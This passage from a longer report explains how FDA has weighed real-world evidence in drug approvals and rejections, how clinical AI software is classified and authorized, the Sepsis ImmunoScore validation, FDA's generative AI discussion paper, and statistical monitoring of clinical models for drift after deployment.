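FDA first published the catalogue in September 2025, with examples going back to 2011. In June 2026 it added newer cases and medical devices, according to McCool's *FDA expands real-world evidence examples used in regulatory decision-making*. The drug entries, in FDA's *CDER Drug Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence*, are short but often give the agency's reasons.

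The entry closest to the running example is Gamifant (emapalumab), which FDA approved in June 2025 for macrophage activation syndrome, a dangerous overreaction of the immune system. The company had given the drug to 39 patients in two studies without control groups. It had planned to show a complete response in more than 40% of patients, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

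FDA recommended using a control group to help interpret this result. The company collected data from the charts of past patients at nine centers in North America and Europe, covering 2012 to 2022. FDA saw some limitations but considered the two groups similar enough to compare. The past patients' response rates also matched what doctors would expect, since a complete response is unlikely once steroids have failed. The required confirmation came from evidence that the drug also works for a closely related disease.

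The sponsor added this control after a borderline result, although FDA normally wants sponsors to choose controls before a trial begins. The known course of the disease probably helped. If past patients do about as badly as specialists would expect, a reviewer has less reason to suspect that the sponsor picked an unusually unfavorable group.

Records can also support a drug's first approval. In November 2025, FDA approved Kygevvi (doxecitine and doxribtimine) for a rare genetic disease, thymidine kinase 2 deficiency. The company compared survival in 78 treated patients with survival in 78 untreated ones. The treated patients came from a trial, two chart reviews and an expanded access program, which provides unapproved drugs to seriously ill people outside trials. Data on the untreated patients came from published reports and another chart review.

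The company matched the two groups by age when symptoms began, in broad bands such as two years or younger. That would be far too little for most cancers, where disease stage, fitness and earlier treatment all affect survival. But the outcome was hard to misjudge, because recording a death depends much less on a doctor's opinion than recording tumor growth does.

Kebilidi's main study compared only 12 treated patients with 44 untreated patients who had the same severe enzyme deficiency. Results from so few patients can be convincing when the outcome is rare without treatment, as a calculation with invented rates shows. If 2% of untreated patients would reach a certain milestone, the probability that four or more of 12 would reach it without an effective treatment is about 1 in 14,000. If 40% would reach it anyway, the probability is about 77%. The sponsor in the running example is much closer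 to the 40% case, because many past patients did well for six months on the older treatments.

In 2021, FDA approved Prograf (tacrolimus) for lung transplants, a use that was already widespread among doctors. The company studied death and transplant failure within a year, using a registry of all US lung transplants from 1999 to 2017 and federal death records. According to *FDA official offers examples of RWE being used to secure drug approval* (Eglovitch, 2026), the company discussed the study design with FDA several times and supplied patient-level data and its analysis code, so FDA could check the data and repeat the analysis.

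### Evidence that played a smaller part

When FDA reports that real-world evidence "contributed" to an approval, the contribution may be small. In April 2025, FDA extended its approval of Isturisa (osilodrostat) from one form of Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder, to all forms. The main evidence was the original trial. A French study of patient records was one of four pieces of confirmatory evidence, along with the shared biology of the different forms, the way the drug blocks cortisol production, and a small Japanese trial.

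Real-world evidence played a larger part in FDA's November 2024 approval of a new dosing schedule for Acetadote (acetylcysteine), an antidote for acetaminophen overdose. Randomized trials were considered unethical and impractical. In records from three Danish centers and in published studies, a two-bag infusion worked about as well as the older three-bag one and caused fewer allergy-like reactions. The records compared two ways of giving an established drug, which is an easier question than whether a new drug works.

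Other companies have used patient records mainly as evidence of safety. FDA could infer from existing data that Vimpat (lacosamide), an epilepsy drug, works in children, but it needed safety data on a higher starting dose. The company supplied that data from the health records of more than 680 patients in a network of children's hospitals, according to Walker in *FDA publishes new landscape analysis of real-world evidence in regulatory decision-making*.

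FDA discounted part of the safety evidence for Onapgo (apomorphine), an infusion for advanced Parkinson's disease that it approved in February 2025. Too few trial patients had taken high doses for a long time, so the company added records from Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands. FDA considered these data necessary for approval but kept them out of the drug's labeling because it found the information on side effects too limited.

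The analysis covered 63 patients from the records and 11 from trials, and none had a documented serious side effect. Even if the clinics had recorded every serious side effect, zero in 74 patients would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, the upper 95% confidence limit. If they had recorded only half of those in the 63 patients, the limit would be about 7%. A doctor or patient reading "no serious adverse events" on a label would probably assume the drug was safer than these data could show.

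### Troriluzole and selinexor

The best-documented recent refusal concerns troriluzole, Biohaven's drug for spinocerebellar ataxia, a rare disease that gradually destroys coordination. The drug missed its main goal in a phase 3 trial, and FDA refused to review the first application in 2023, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Biohaven approval request for troriluzole, triggering R&D cost cutting*. Biohaven then compared treated patients with untreated patients from outside the trial over three years and reported positive results in September 2024. FDA turned down the new application in November 2025, the same week it approved Kygevvi.

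Global Key Solutions' *FDA CRL*, a summary of the agency's letter, gives these objections to the study:

- The treated and untreated patients were not comparable enough, and the matching left out important confounders.
- Some sites contributed to both groups, which could have affected who entered each group and how staff judged their progress.
- Many data were missing, and assessments took place at systematically different times.
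- The two groups' measurements used different methods.
- The study was neither blinded nor specified in advance.

FDA had already warned the company that such a study would be insufficient.

In Senate testimony, Schmahmann (2026) disputed the decision. He said Biohaven had sent FDA the protocol and analysis plan for review, and that the study had nine prespecified endpoints that FDA had approved. The untreated patients came from two carefully designed research studies at academic centers in the US and Europe. He said troriluzole slowed the disease by 50% to 70%, and that patients' reports and their doctors' observations supported this.

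The two accounts of prespecification may be compatible. A company can fix its endpoints before running a new comparison and still choose that comparison after seeing a trial fail. The failed trial is a good reason for caution, because a large benefit that appears only without randomization could come from differences between the groups. But the failure doesn't prove the drug is useless, since a benefit in a slowly progressing disease may take longer than an ordinary trial to appear. Patients have no approved treatment in the meantime.

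FDA is now reconsidering the drug. It has accepted a new application, plans to consult an expert panel and expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027 (Alvarado, 2026, *Biohaven’s previously rejected rare disease drug to get fresh FDA review*). A reversal would be an important precedent, especially if FDA explained whether new evidence or a different reading of the old evidence led to it.

An older cancer case is closer to the running example. Karyopharm sought approval of selinexor (Xpovio) for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, based on a trial without a control group. The company compared the survival of 122 trial patients with that of 64 similar patients from a database of cancer patients' health records. FDA judged the study inadequate for comparing survival, according to Citeline's *Xpovio's US FDA Review*.

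FDA's outside advisers voted to delay approval. The company then submitted some data from a phase 3 trial, and FDA granted accelerated approval for a narrower use, Pink Sheet reported. The comparison with past patients had failed, so counting this approval as a success for real-world evidence would be misleading, even though the application contained such evidence.

The FDA has raised similar objections in other reviews. MedPath's *Real World Evidence Increasingly Influences FDA Drug Approvals*, a report on a study of FDA reviews, quotes the agency rejecting one set of results because of "immortal time bias, selection bias, misclassification, confounding, and missing data". Reviewers raised concerns about sample size in eight studies, and in three cases they noted that the sponsor had left out patient-level data. A more accurate language model could reduce misclassification and might recover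 some missing data from notes, but it would not help with immortal time bias or small samples.

### The Advancing RWE Program

Since 2022, FDA's *Advancing Real-World Evidence Program* has let a few sponsors learn about such objections before they design a study. A sponsor must have an investigational new drug (IND) number, which FDA assigns to a drug in human testing, or a number reserved for a future IND. The sponsor sends a proposal of up to 12 pages on the study design, data sources, analysis and access to patient-level data. FDA considers requests twice a year and currently accepts one to four each time. An accepted sponsor gets a first meeting and up to three more, with a written summary within 30 days of each.

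In return, the sponsor agrees that FDA may discuss the study's design in public, even before the drug is approved. FDA keeps the names of the company and the drug confidential. Others could learn the agency's views on a design from these discussions without waiting years for a decision.

FDA has rejected most requests to join its Advancing RWE program, accepting five of the 26 it received in the first five rounds, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA official updates on advancing RWE program, lists common reasons for rejection*. One of the five was for a health-records study of children during flu season. FDA turned down studies whose results would be hard to interpret, for example because patients varied too much or doctors adjusted the treatment to each patient's response. It also turned down studies that would provide only supporting evidence, and sponsors who could get advice more easily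 elsewhere.

The program would be a poor fit for the sponsor in the running example, who wants a first approval, because it is mainly for new uses of approved drugs and for post-approval studies. The sponsor also couldn't use it just to ask whether a language model may determine progression, because FDA excludes projects that only develop methods or validate an endpoint. An ordinary formal meeting would be a better place to raise both issues.

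The program is also ending. According to minutes that FDA (2025) published, FDA wanted to continue it in November 2025, but drug companies said it had led to less use of real-world evidence than they expected. By January, FDA (2026) planned to drop the program from the next user-fee agreement. McCool reported in *FDA invites sponsors to seek early RWE advice* that the last deadline for requests is 31 March 2027.

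Under the proposed agreement for fiscal 2028 to 2032, sponsors would discuss these studies with FDA's specialists in ordinary formal meetings. FDA would also prioritize reviewing protocols for the main studies of effectiveness, including design questions the sponsor needs answered before the study starts. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that Congress must pass new legislation for the user fees to continue. FDA has until 31 December 2026 to turn what it learned from the program into new or updated guidance.

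### No public precedent for evidence from a model

No public FDA decision on a drug or biological product shows that the outcome depended on evidence that a machine-learning model extracted or generated from patient records. The catalogue's entries for drug and biologic approvals do not mention machine learning, and FDA's yearly tables have no column for it. The entry for Gamifant mentions "medical chart abstraction", which usually means that people read the charts.

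Some of these submissions may still have used a model. An entry that lists only "medical records" as the source could include values that software extracted, and reviewers may have regarded the extraction as routine data preparation. But a sponsor can't cite a precedent that only FDA and another company know about. The sponsor in the running example could cite Gamifant to argue that past patients' charts can provide a control group, but it would have to show separately that its language model extracts data from those charts well enough.

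FDA's counts of AI submissions cover every use of AI, including laboratory research, manufacturing and safety monitoring, so they can't show how many sponsors used a model to extract evidence from records. In January 2025, FDA said it had experience with more than 500 drug and biologic submissions with AI components since 2016. The total had passed 1,000 by June 2026, up from a single submission in 2016.

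At the June 2026 conference, FDA officials said that more submissions were combining AI with real-world evidence, but Eglovitch's account gives no number. Marie Bradley, who advises the drug center on real-world evidence, called the two "complementary tools". Anindita Saha said sponsors were using AI in clinical trials to establish endpoints, select patients and predict outcomes. When an audience member asked whether FDA would publish information about the 1,000 submissions, Saha replied that some of it was confidential and that the agency was still working out how best to share the rest.

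FDA could share some of this information without revealing any company's secrets. The proposed user-fee agreement would continue the yearly reports on real-world evidence, which are already anonymous except for approved products. The agency could add a row for studies in which a model determined the main outcome or helped build the control group, and state how many it accepted.

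## When the model is itself the medical device

The sponsor's language model in the running example reads past patients' notes and doesn't guide anyone's treatment, so it isn't a medical device. That could change if the company sold it to hospitals to tell oncologists which current patients were getting worse. Under federal law, software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The company would then have to find out whether it needs FDA authorization to sell it.

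### When decision support is exempt

The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals decide about a patient's care. FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in a final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version in January. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
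- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Small design changes can therefore decide whether the sponsor's model is a device. These versions are illustrations, and FDA could judge them differently.

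| What the software does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Shows an oncologist the passages in the notes that suggest progression, with treatment options from guidelines | Exempt |
| Looks for progression on the scans themselves | Device, because it analyzes images |
| Gives the oncologist a risk score with no explanation | Device, because the oncologist can't review its basis |
| Tells the patient that the cancer has progressed | Device, because the user isn't a health professional |

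FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The software may still legally be a device, but FDA doesn't plan to enforce the device requirements. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Companies have an incentive to decide that their software's answer is the only appropriate one.

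FDA also removed "time-critical" decisions as a reason for failing the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. The time frame of a prediction can still make a tool a device, though. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* describes one of FDA's examples, a tool that predicts heart disease from established data such as blood pressure and smoking history. The tool can be exempt, but it becomes a device if it predicts imminent events or uses unvalidated inputs. A tool that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within a day would probably still be a device.

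### Three routes to market

The FDA puts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) or class III (high risk). A device's route to market depends largely on its class and whether similar devices exist.

| Route | When it applies | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one |
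| De Novo | Risk is low or moderate and no similar device exists | FDA's controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | The device's own evidence gives that assurance |

Most AI devices have reached the market through 510(k), which requires a new device to have the same intended use as an earlier one. Any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A language model that predicts sepsis from doctors' notes could fail this test if the earlier device used only laboratory values and vital signs. FDA might decide that misreading a note is a new kind of risk, and the company would then need another route to market.

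Performance can also slip when each new model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose FDA accepted each new model if its sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below its predecessor's. After five generations, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% even though every model passed. FDA can prevent this by setting requirements that don't depend on the earlier device.

The FDA often sets requirements for these models through the De Novo pathway, in which it creates a new type of device and attaches special controls. These controls are legally binding conditions for every device of that type. Later companies can use the 510(k) pathway, but their devices must also meet the special controls.

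Premarket approval is the most demanding route because the company can't rely on its device's similarity to another product and usually needs clinical studies of the device itself. A model that started a dangerous treatment without a doctor's approval might need this review, but one that gives a doctor a risk score usually wouldn't.

### What the January 2025 draft asks for

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what companies should submit for an AI device through any of these routes. It came out at the same time as the draft on AI in drug submissions, and the two overlap considerably.

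The FDA wants a description of the data used to train and test the model, including where and when the company collected them, which patients it left out, and how experts determined the correct answers. As in the draft guidance for drugs, the data should be representative, and the test data should be independent of the training data.

For validation, FDA recommends confidence intervals, as it does for drugs, and explicitly asks for results by relevant subgroup. If users have to interpret the model's output, the company should also test whether they interpret it correctly. The labeling should explain the model's inputs and outputs, the data used to develop and test it, its measured performance and its known limitations. FDA provides a sample model card, which summarizes this information briefly in a standard format. If companies included such cards in their public summaries, hospitals could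 find much of the information those summaries now omit.

The document still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. FDA put the final version on its fiscal 2026 B-list of guidance it will publish if resources permit. Michelle Tarver, the device center's director, said in the spring that the center still planned to finalize it, according to MedTech Dive.

### Testing the Sepsis ImmunoScore

FDA had already imposed similar requirements, as binding conditions, on a tool that predicts sepsis. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, uses up to 22 values from a patient's health record to produce a score from 0 to 100 and assign the patient to one of four risk categories. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues) describes it as the first AI tool for sepsis that FDA authorized. Epic's sepsis model was in wide use by then.

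*Sepsis ImmunoScore*, an FDA decision summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a model that Prenosis trained on 2,366 patients from three hospitals in Illinois and Missouri. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. Its 22 inputs are age, vital signs and blood tests. It gives no score if any of 12 required inputs is missing, but it can estimate the other ten when they are missing.

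Prenosis couldn't have built the model from patient records alone, because hospitals don't routinely measure two of the values it requires, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein. The company had a laboratory measure them in frozen blood samples, and then had to show that frozen samples gave the same scores as fresh ones. Among about 100 patients with fresh procalcitonin results, three moved to a neighboring risk category.

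For the main test, Prenosis used 698 patients from hospitals in Boston, Chicago and Royal Oak, Michigan. It had originally planned a single test group that included patients from the training hospitals but, according to Bhargava and colleagues, FDA told it to report new hospitals separately. The model performed about as well at the new hospitals (AUROC 0.81) as it did for 393 other patients at two of the training hospitals (0.80).

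The test hospitals in Chicago and Royal Oak also supplied 180 of the 366 tuning patients, according to FDA's summary, even though the summary describes the test hospitals as independent of the training and tuning sites. Only the Boston hospital, with 356 of the 698 test patients, had no part in developing the model. The overlap probably had little effect on the results, because Prenosis used the tuning data to check whether the model needed more training. But the Boston result alone would be a better guide to how the model performs at other hospitals.

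Three physicians read each patient's full chart without seeing the score and decided by majority vote whether the patient had sepsis. They worked at the hospital that had treated the patient, although the FDA recommends physicians from other institutions. Prenosis therefore had outside physicians review abstracts of 70 charts, who agreed with the original decisions on 68.

### What the results mean for patients

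The AUROC was 0.81, and the lower bound of its confidence interval (0.76 to 0.86) was just above the goal of 0.75. The results by risk category are easier to interpret.

| Risk category | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 232 | 7 | 3% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 | 13% |
| High | 276 | 101 | 37% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 | 70% |

If a hospital acted on high and very high scores, it would catch 124 of the 151 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 82%. It would also flag 185 of the 547 patients without sepsis, which gives a specificity of 66% and a PPV of 40%.

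Elsewhere in its summary, FDA counts 164 patients with sepsis, 13 more than in the risk categories. Those 13 presumably got no score because a required value was missing. If they are counted as missed cases, sensitivity falls to 76%.

Every patient in the study had a blood culture because a doctor suspected an infection, and 22% had sepsis. If a hospital used the score in a group where only 5% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 11%. FDA had a good reason to limit the tool to patients with an order for a blood culture.

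The score was better at detecting existing sepsis than at predicting it. Of the 99 patients who already had sepsis when the result came, 85 were in the two highest categories, compared with 39 of the 52 who developed it later. Prenosis combined the two groups in its main result after consulting the FDA, because doctors treat both in much the same way.

The FDA was concerned about the seven patients with sepsis in the low-risk category, since a low score could delay treatment. Prenosis found that none of the seven died, compared with 13% of septic patients overall. This comparison isn't very informative, because seven patients who each had a 13% risk of dying would still have a 38% chance of all surviving.

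Combining the seven septic patients in the low category with the 20 in the medium category gives stronger evidence. None of these 27 patients needed drugs to raise dangerously low blood pressure within a day, compared with 20% of all septic patients. The FDA accepted that patients with lower scores tended to be less ill.

But their doctors never saw the score. Prenosis calculated it afterwards from stored data, so it didn't affect the patients' treatment. The study can't show what would have happened if a low score had persuaded a doctor to wait.

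### FDA's conditions for sepsis tools

FDA authorized the tool through De Novo on 2 April 2024, 333 days after receiving the request, and put it in class II (FDA, 2024). The law sets a 120-day limit for these reviews, though companies often spend part of the review time answering FDA's questions.

Doctors may use the score for adults in the emergency department or hospital when they suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. They shouldn't base a decision on the score alone or use it to monitor treatment. The special controls apply to any later tool of this type, which will also need a 510(k). They require the company to:

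- test the model on representative patients whose data it didn't use for development
- justify the reference standard and the performance goals clinically
- report results by hospital and relevant demographic group
- test how missing or inaccurate inputs affect the score
- show that users can interpret the results correctly
- disclose the data, the results and any groups for whom the model may work less well in the labeling
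- monitor performance after the tool goes on sale

These conditions also limit the gradual decline in performance that repeated 510(k) comparisons could allow. A second sepsis tool can't qualify simply by being almost as good as the first, because its company has to justify its own performance goals.

### Other devices tested on routine records

In 2026, the FDA published 73 examples of device authorizations from fiscal 2020 to 2025 that used real-world evidence. Several involved software that the FDA cleared after companies tested it on data from ordinary care.

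One machine-learning tool predicts when an intensive-care patient's circulation will become unstable. The company that makes it tested its predictions on records of past stays, comparing them with physicians' reviews of the same records. Two other companies tested AI software that analyzes electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They compared the software's output with ultrasound measurements of how well the heart pumped, using records from several US sites. Two clearances for sleep software relied on archived overnight recordings that clinicians had already scored by hand.

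Routine records suit this kind of test because they often already contain both the device's input and the correct answer. No doctor has to change a patient's care, and a company can include far more patients than it could recruit. But if the company checks an electrocardiogram tool against heart ultrasounds, the patients will usually be people whose doctors suspected a problem. The tool could do well on them and still give many false alarms in people with no symptoms, so the company would have to test it separately on such people before promoting it for screening.

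FDA notes that the 73 examples aren't a complete list, and they include no rejections.

### How few devices have outcome studies

All these tests measured whether the software gave the right answer. Abulibdeh and colleagues instead looked for studies of what happened to patients. They used FDA's database and a catalogue from the American College of Radiology to identify 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They then searched the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and the medical literature database PubMed for studies linked to those devices.

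The 34 devices with registered prospective trials were 2.5% of the total. Twelve devices had posted results, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

The search would miss trials registered only in another country and could miss trials that didn't name the product. The count of 12 publications looks far too low as a measure of all published research, since Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 tests of radiology software. FDA may not have authorized all of that software, however. Windecker and colleagues found clinical performance studies for more than half of the devices they examined, so the figure of three doesn't mean that FDA authorized the other 1,354 without clinical evidence.

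Defenders of the current system can reply that the FDA is supposed to test whether a device performs its stated function. Most AI devices analyze images, and many do work that a radiologist would otherwise do, such as measuring an organ. If the measurement is correct, the patient's survival depends mostly on what doctors do with it. Requiring a trial that measures deaths for every such device would be expensive and pointless.

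I find this convincing for measurement software but much less so for a tool like the ImmunoScore, which is useful only if it changes treatment. Doctors could ignore an accurate score, or trust a low one too much. But a trial to show that the tool reduces deaths would have to be large. In the main test, 4.7% of patients died in hospital. A randomized trial would need about 12,600 patients, 18 times as many as in that test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3.7%. A company might reasonably start with outcomes that can be measured sooner, such as the time to antibiotics and the number of patients who receive them unnecessarily.

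### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

By September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Generative tools are hard to test because users can ask them almost anything, and the same question can get different answers.

On 18 August 2026, FDA's device center published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA takes no position on whether the ideas in it would need new laws. FDA asked for comments by 19 October.

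The center proposes to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence. At the lowest, the software only provides information, such as a risk score for heart disease. At the second, it directs someone to do something, such as go to an emergency room. At the third, it acts under a professional's supervision, and at the highest, it acts alone. Risk varies even at the highest level, since software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat could do less harm than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

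This resembles the combination of model influence and decision consequence in FDA's draft guidance for drugs, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. But a conversation is harder to rate than a single prediction, because a chatbot might begin with general information about chest pain and, ten messages later, tell the patient to stay at home.

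The FDA would assess such a device partly as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The company would first run benchmarks, which are reusable tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safe behavior. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several options for this second step, from tests on past patients' data to prospective studies. In a "shadow deployment", the device runs during real care but nobody acts on its output.

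Benchmarks alone can't rule out rare, dangerous answers. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 3,000 per million questions. This calculation assumes that the test questions resemble what patients ask. The limits of benchmarks may be why the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

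The paper also suggests a way to handle proprietary models. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that many products build on, could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about them. With the developer's permission, a device company could then refer to that information in its own submission. The company would still have to evaluate its finished device.

### What commenters want changed

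FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, supports judging risk by independence and consequences but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It worries that two companies could rate similar devices differently, or that a small difference in rating could greatly change what FDA requires. It also opposes treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. FDA is considering this because patients may be less able to recognize a wrong answer, which seems right unless a professional checks the output first.

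The Chamber also dislikes the idea of general "competency" and wants companies to test models on specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. Those results would be more useful, because a model can pass a broad medical exam and still miss a stroke. But users of an open-ended chatbot will ask for things beyond any list of tasks, so the company should also test how the chatbot handles requests outside its intended use.

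Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for tests device makers already run. She thinks the FDA should first explain how a company can define acceptable performance for a product whose answers vary. She also doubts that the agency will accept more uncertainty before authorization, because it has offered that tradeoff before and been reluctant to follow through.

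Other critics are more concerned about products outside the FDA's review. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots even if their makers don't market them for health. The discussion paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," said Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, and many companies are staying with administrative uses in the meantime.

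Formal rules could take years. Covington points out that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents years later. In between, companies learned the agency's policy from individual authorizations. The authorization of the first generative AI device may set a precedent in the same way.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

Academic hospitals have large collections of records and often develop models for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for these models. He argues that the government should neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

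The argument for treating such hospitals differently is that they can test a model on the patients it will affect and correct it when care changes. Requiring a full FDA submission for every model might lead hospitals to stop building them, or to buy a commercial one that suits their patients less well. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic centers like hers already examine AI tools closely.

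But a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous when the hospital wrote the software, and a hospital that judges its own model has an interest in the result. Its test may be too small to reveal problems in a minority of its patients. Congress could reasonably excuse these hospitals from a full submission but still require separate test data, results for each main patient group, and an outside review of high-risk models. If another hospital wanted to use the model, the developer should have to go through the FDA's ordinary review routes.

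## Monitoring and changing a model after authorization

The sponsor in the running example runs its language model on 400 past patients' charts, saves the answers and compares them with the trial. If the hospitals change how they write notes a year later, the result stays the same because the sponsor doesn't run the model again for that application. Someone could still find an error in the original analysis. In its January 2025 draft on AI in drug submissions, FDA says it typically assesses output that is locked in this way.

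A model that stays in use keeps reading new data. Hospital software that warns of sepsis reads new patients' data every day, and a drug company's system for sorting side-effect reports reads new reports as they arrive. The sponsor's language model would also stay in use if FDA required a five-year study after approval and the company used the model to read each new patient's notes.

### How a model gets worse without changing

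FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on how to measure AI devices in ordinary use, attributes drift to changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and health care infrastructure. It uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" interchangeably. Separating the causes is more useful for monitoring, because a different check detects each one.

In the previous section's example, the sponsor sells its model to hospitals. Suppose the commercial version estimates each cancer patient's risk of progression within six months and alerts the oncologist when the risk is high.

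| What changes | Example | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The hospital treats more people with early-stage cancer | A smaller share of alerts is correct |
| Records | A laboratory switches units, so a glucose value of 180 becomes 10 | Input values jump |
| Treatment | A new drug slows the cancer in everyone | Fewer events than the model predicted |
| The model | A vendor replaces the underlying language model | The same test charts get different answers |

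The change in patients alone can greatly reduce the tool's PPV. Suppose the tool is as accurate as the model in the earlier 10,000-patient example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. When 10% of patients have progression within six months, its PPV is again 67%. If only 2% do, it correctly flags 180 of 10,000 patients and wrongly flags 490. PPV falls to 27%, so almost three in four alerts are false, even though the software and its error rates haven't changed.

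Oncologists who get that many false alerts may stop reading them. FDA's request lists user behavior and workflow among the things that can affect a system in practice, and testing the software alone would miss both.

### A monitoring scheme, step by step

The company can check the inputs first, because it doesn't have to wait for any outcomes. Each month it compares the new data with the data from the original test, looking at missing values, averages and impossible results. One common summary is the population stability index, which adds up the changes across categories:

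index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of patients with a missing blood test rises from 5% to 10%, the index is about 0.04, and if it rises from 5% to 30%, the index is 0.52. Analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change, but that is only a rule of thumb. The harm from a shift also depends on how much the model relies on that input, so a large shift may be harmless and a small one may not be.

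The next step is to check calibration by comparing predicted risks with what happened. If 1,000 patients had an average predicted risk of 10%, about 100 should have progression. With chance variation, the number would usually fall between 81 and 119, so 60 events would be a clear sign that the model overestimates risk. The model may still rank patients correctly. If a new drug cut everyone's risk by 40%, the AUROC could stay the same while every prediction was too high. Multiplying the predictions by 0.6 would fix that without retraining.

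However, the company can't judge January's six-month predictions until July, and collecting the records might take until August. If the hospitals use the tool for 1,000 patients a month, it will score about 7,000 patients between a change and the first results. Input checks and expert review of recent charts can give an earlier warning, but they don't replace comparing predictions with outcomes.

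The company also has to decide how bad a result must be to raise an alarm. For example, it might check 100 alerts a month at each of 20 hospitals, where PPV is normally 67%, and want to detect a fall to 55% at any of them.

| Alarm if correct alerts are | False alarms per year, all hospitals | Average delay in noticing the fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fewer than 58 of 100 | About 6 | 1.4 months |
| Fewer than 53 of 100 | About 0.3 | 3.3 months |

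The stricter limit nearly eliminates false alarms but more than doubles the delay, which adds to the wait for outcomes. For a tool that could cause serious harm, six unnecessary investigations a year seem worth accepting to find the problem two months sooner.

Reviewers in the Sentinel study of self-harm needed 6.0 to 11.4 minutes per chart. At that rate, the 20 hospitals would spend 200 to 380 hours a month checking the 2,000 alerts from this one tool.

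The company should decide before the first alarm how it will respond to each likely cause and who can switch the tool off. It should fix a unit error in the data feed, because retraining the model on the wrong values would make things worse. Retraining may also not help when the outcome has become rarer. To bring PPV back to 67% when 2% of patients have progression, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.1% at the same sensitivity. Raising the alert cutoff would increase specificity, but the tool would then miss more true cases. The hospital might do better to use the tool only for patients at higher risk.

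### When a useful warning makes the model look wrong

Monitoring is harder when doctors act on the predictions. For example, 60 of 100 patients the tool flags might progress within six months if their treatment stayed the same. If their oncologists change the treatment and prevent half of those cases, the hospital sees only 30 patients progress, so the tool's positive predictive value (PPV) appears to be 30% instead of 60%. If the new treatment prevented 90% of the cases, PPV would appear to be 6%, although patients would have benefited much more.

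Sensitivity also looks worse than it was. If the tool missed another 20 patients who had progression, its true sensitivity was 60 of 80, or 75%. But the hospital's records contain 30 flagged events and 20 missed ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 30 of 50, or 60%.

Retraining on these records could be dangerous. Patients of this kind have a 30% risk in the records because their oncologists changed their treatment. If the tool alerts doctors only when the risk is above 40%, the retrained version will stop flagging these patients, their oncologists will stop changing the treatment, and the risk will go back to 60%.

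Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have progression and the model flags 70 of them. Oncologists order early scans for those 70 and confirm progression in all of them. Of the 30 patients the model missed, only ten happen to have a scan. The records then contain 80 cases, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 88% instead of 70%.

There are several remedies, and none is free.

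| Remedy | Result in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a random tenth of 1,000 alerts | 60 events among 100 hidden alerts, a PPV of 60% (interval 50% to 69%) | About 30 patients have progression that treatment would have prevented |
| Correct for the effect of treatment | 30 observed events divided by 0.5 gives 60 | If treatment prevents 30% of events, the answer is 43, and if it prevents 70%, the answer is 100 |
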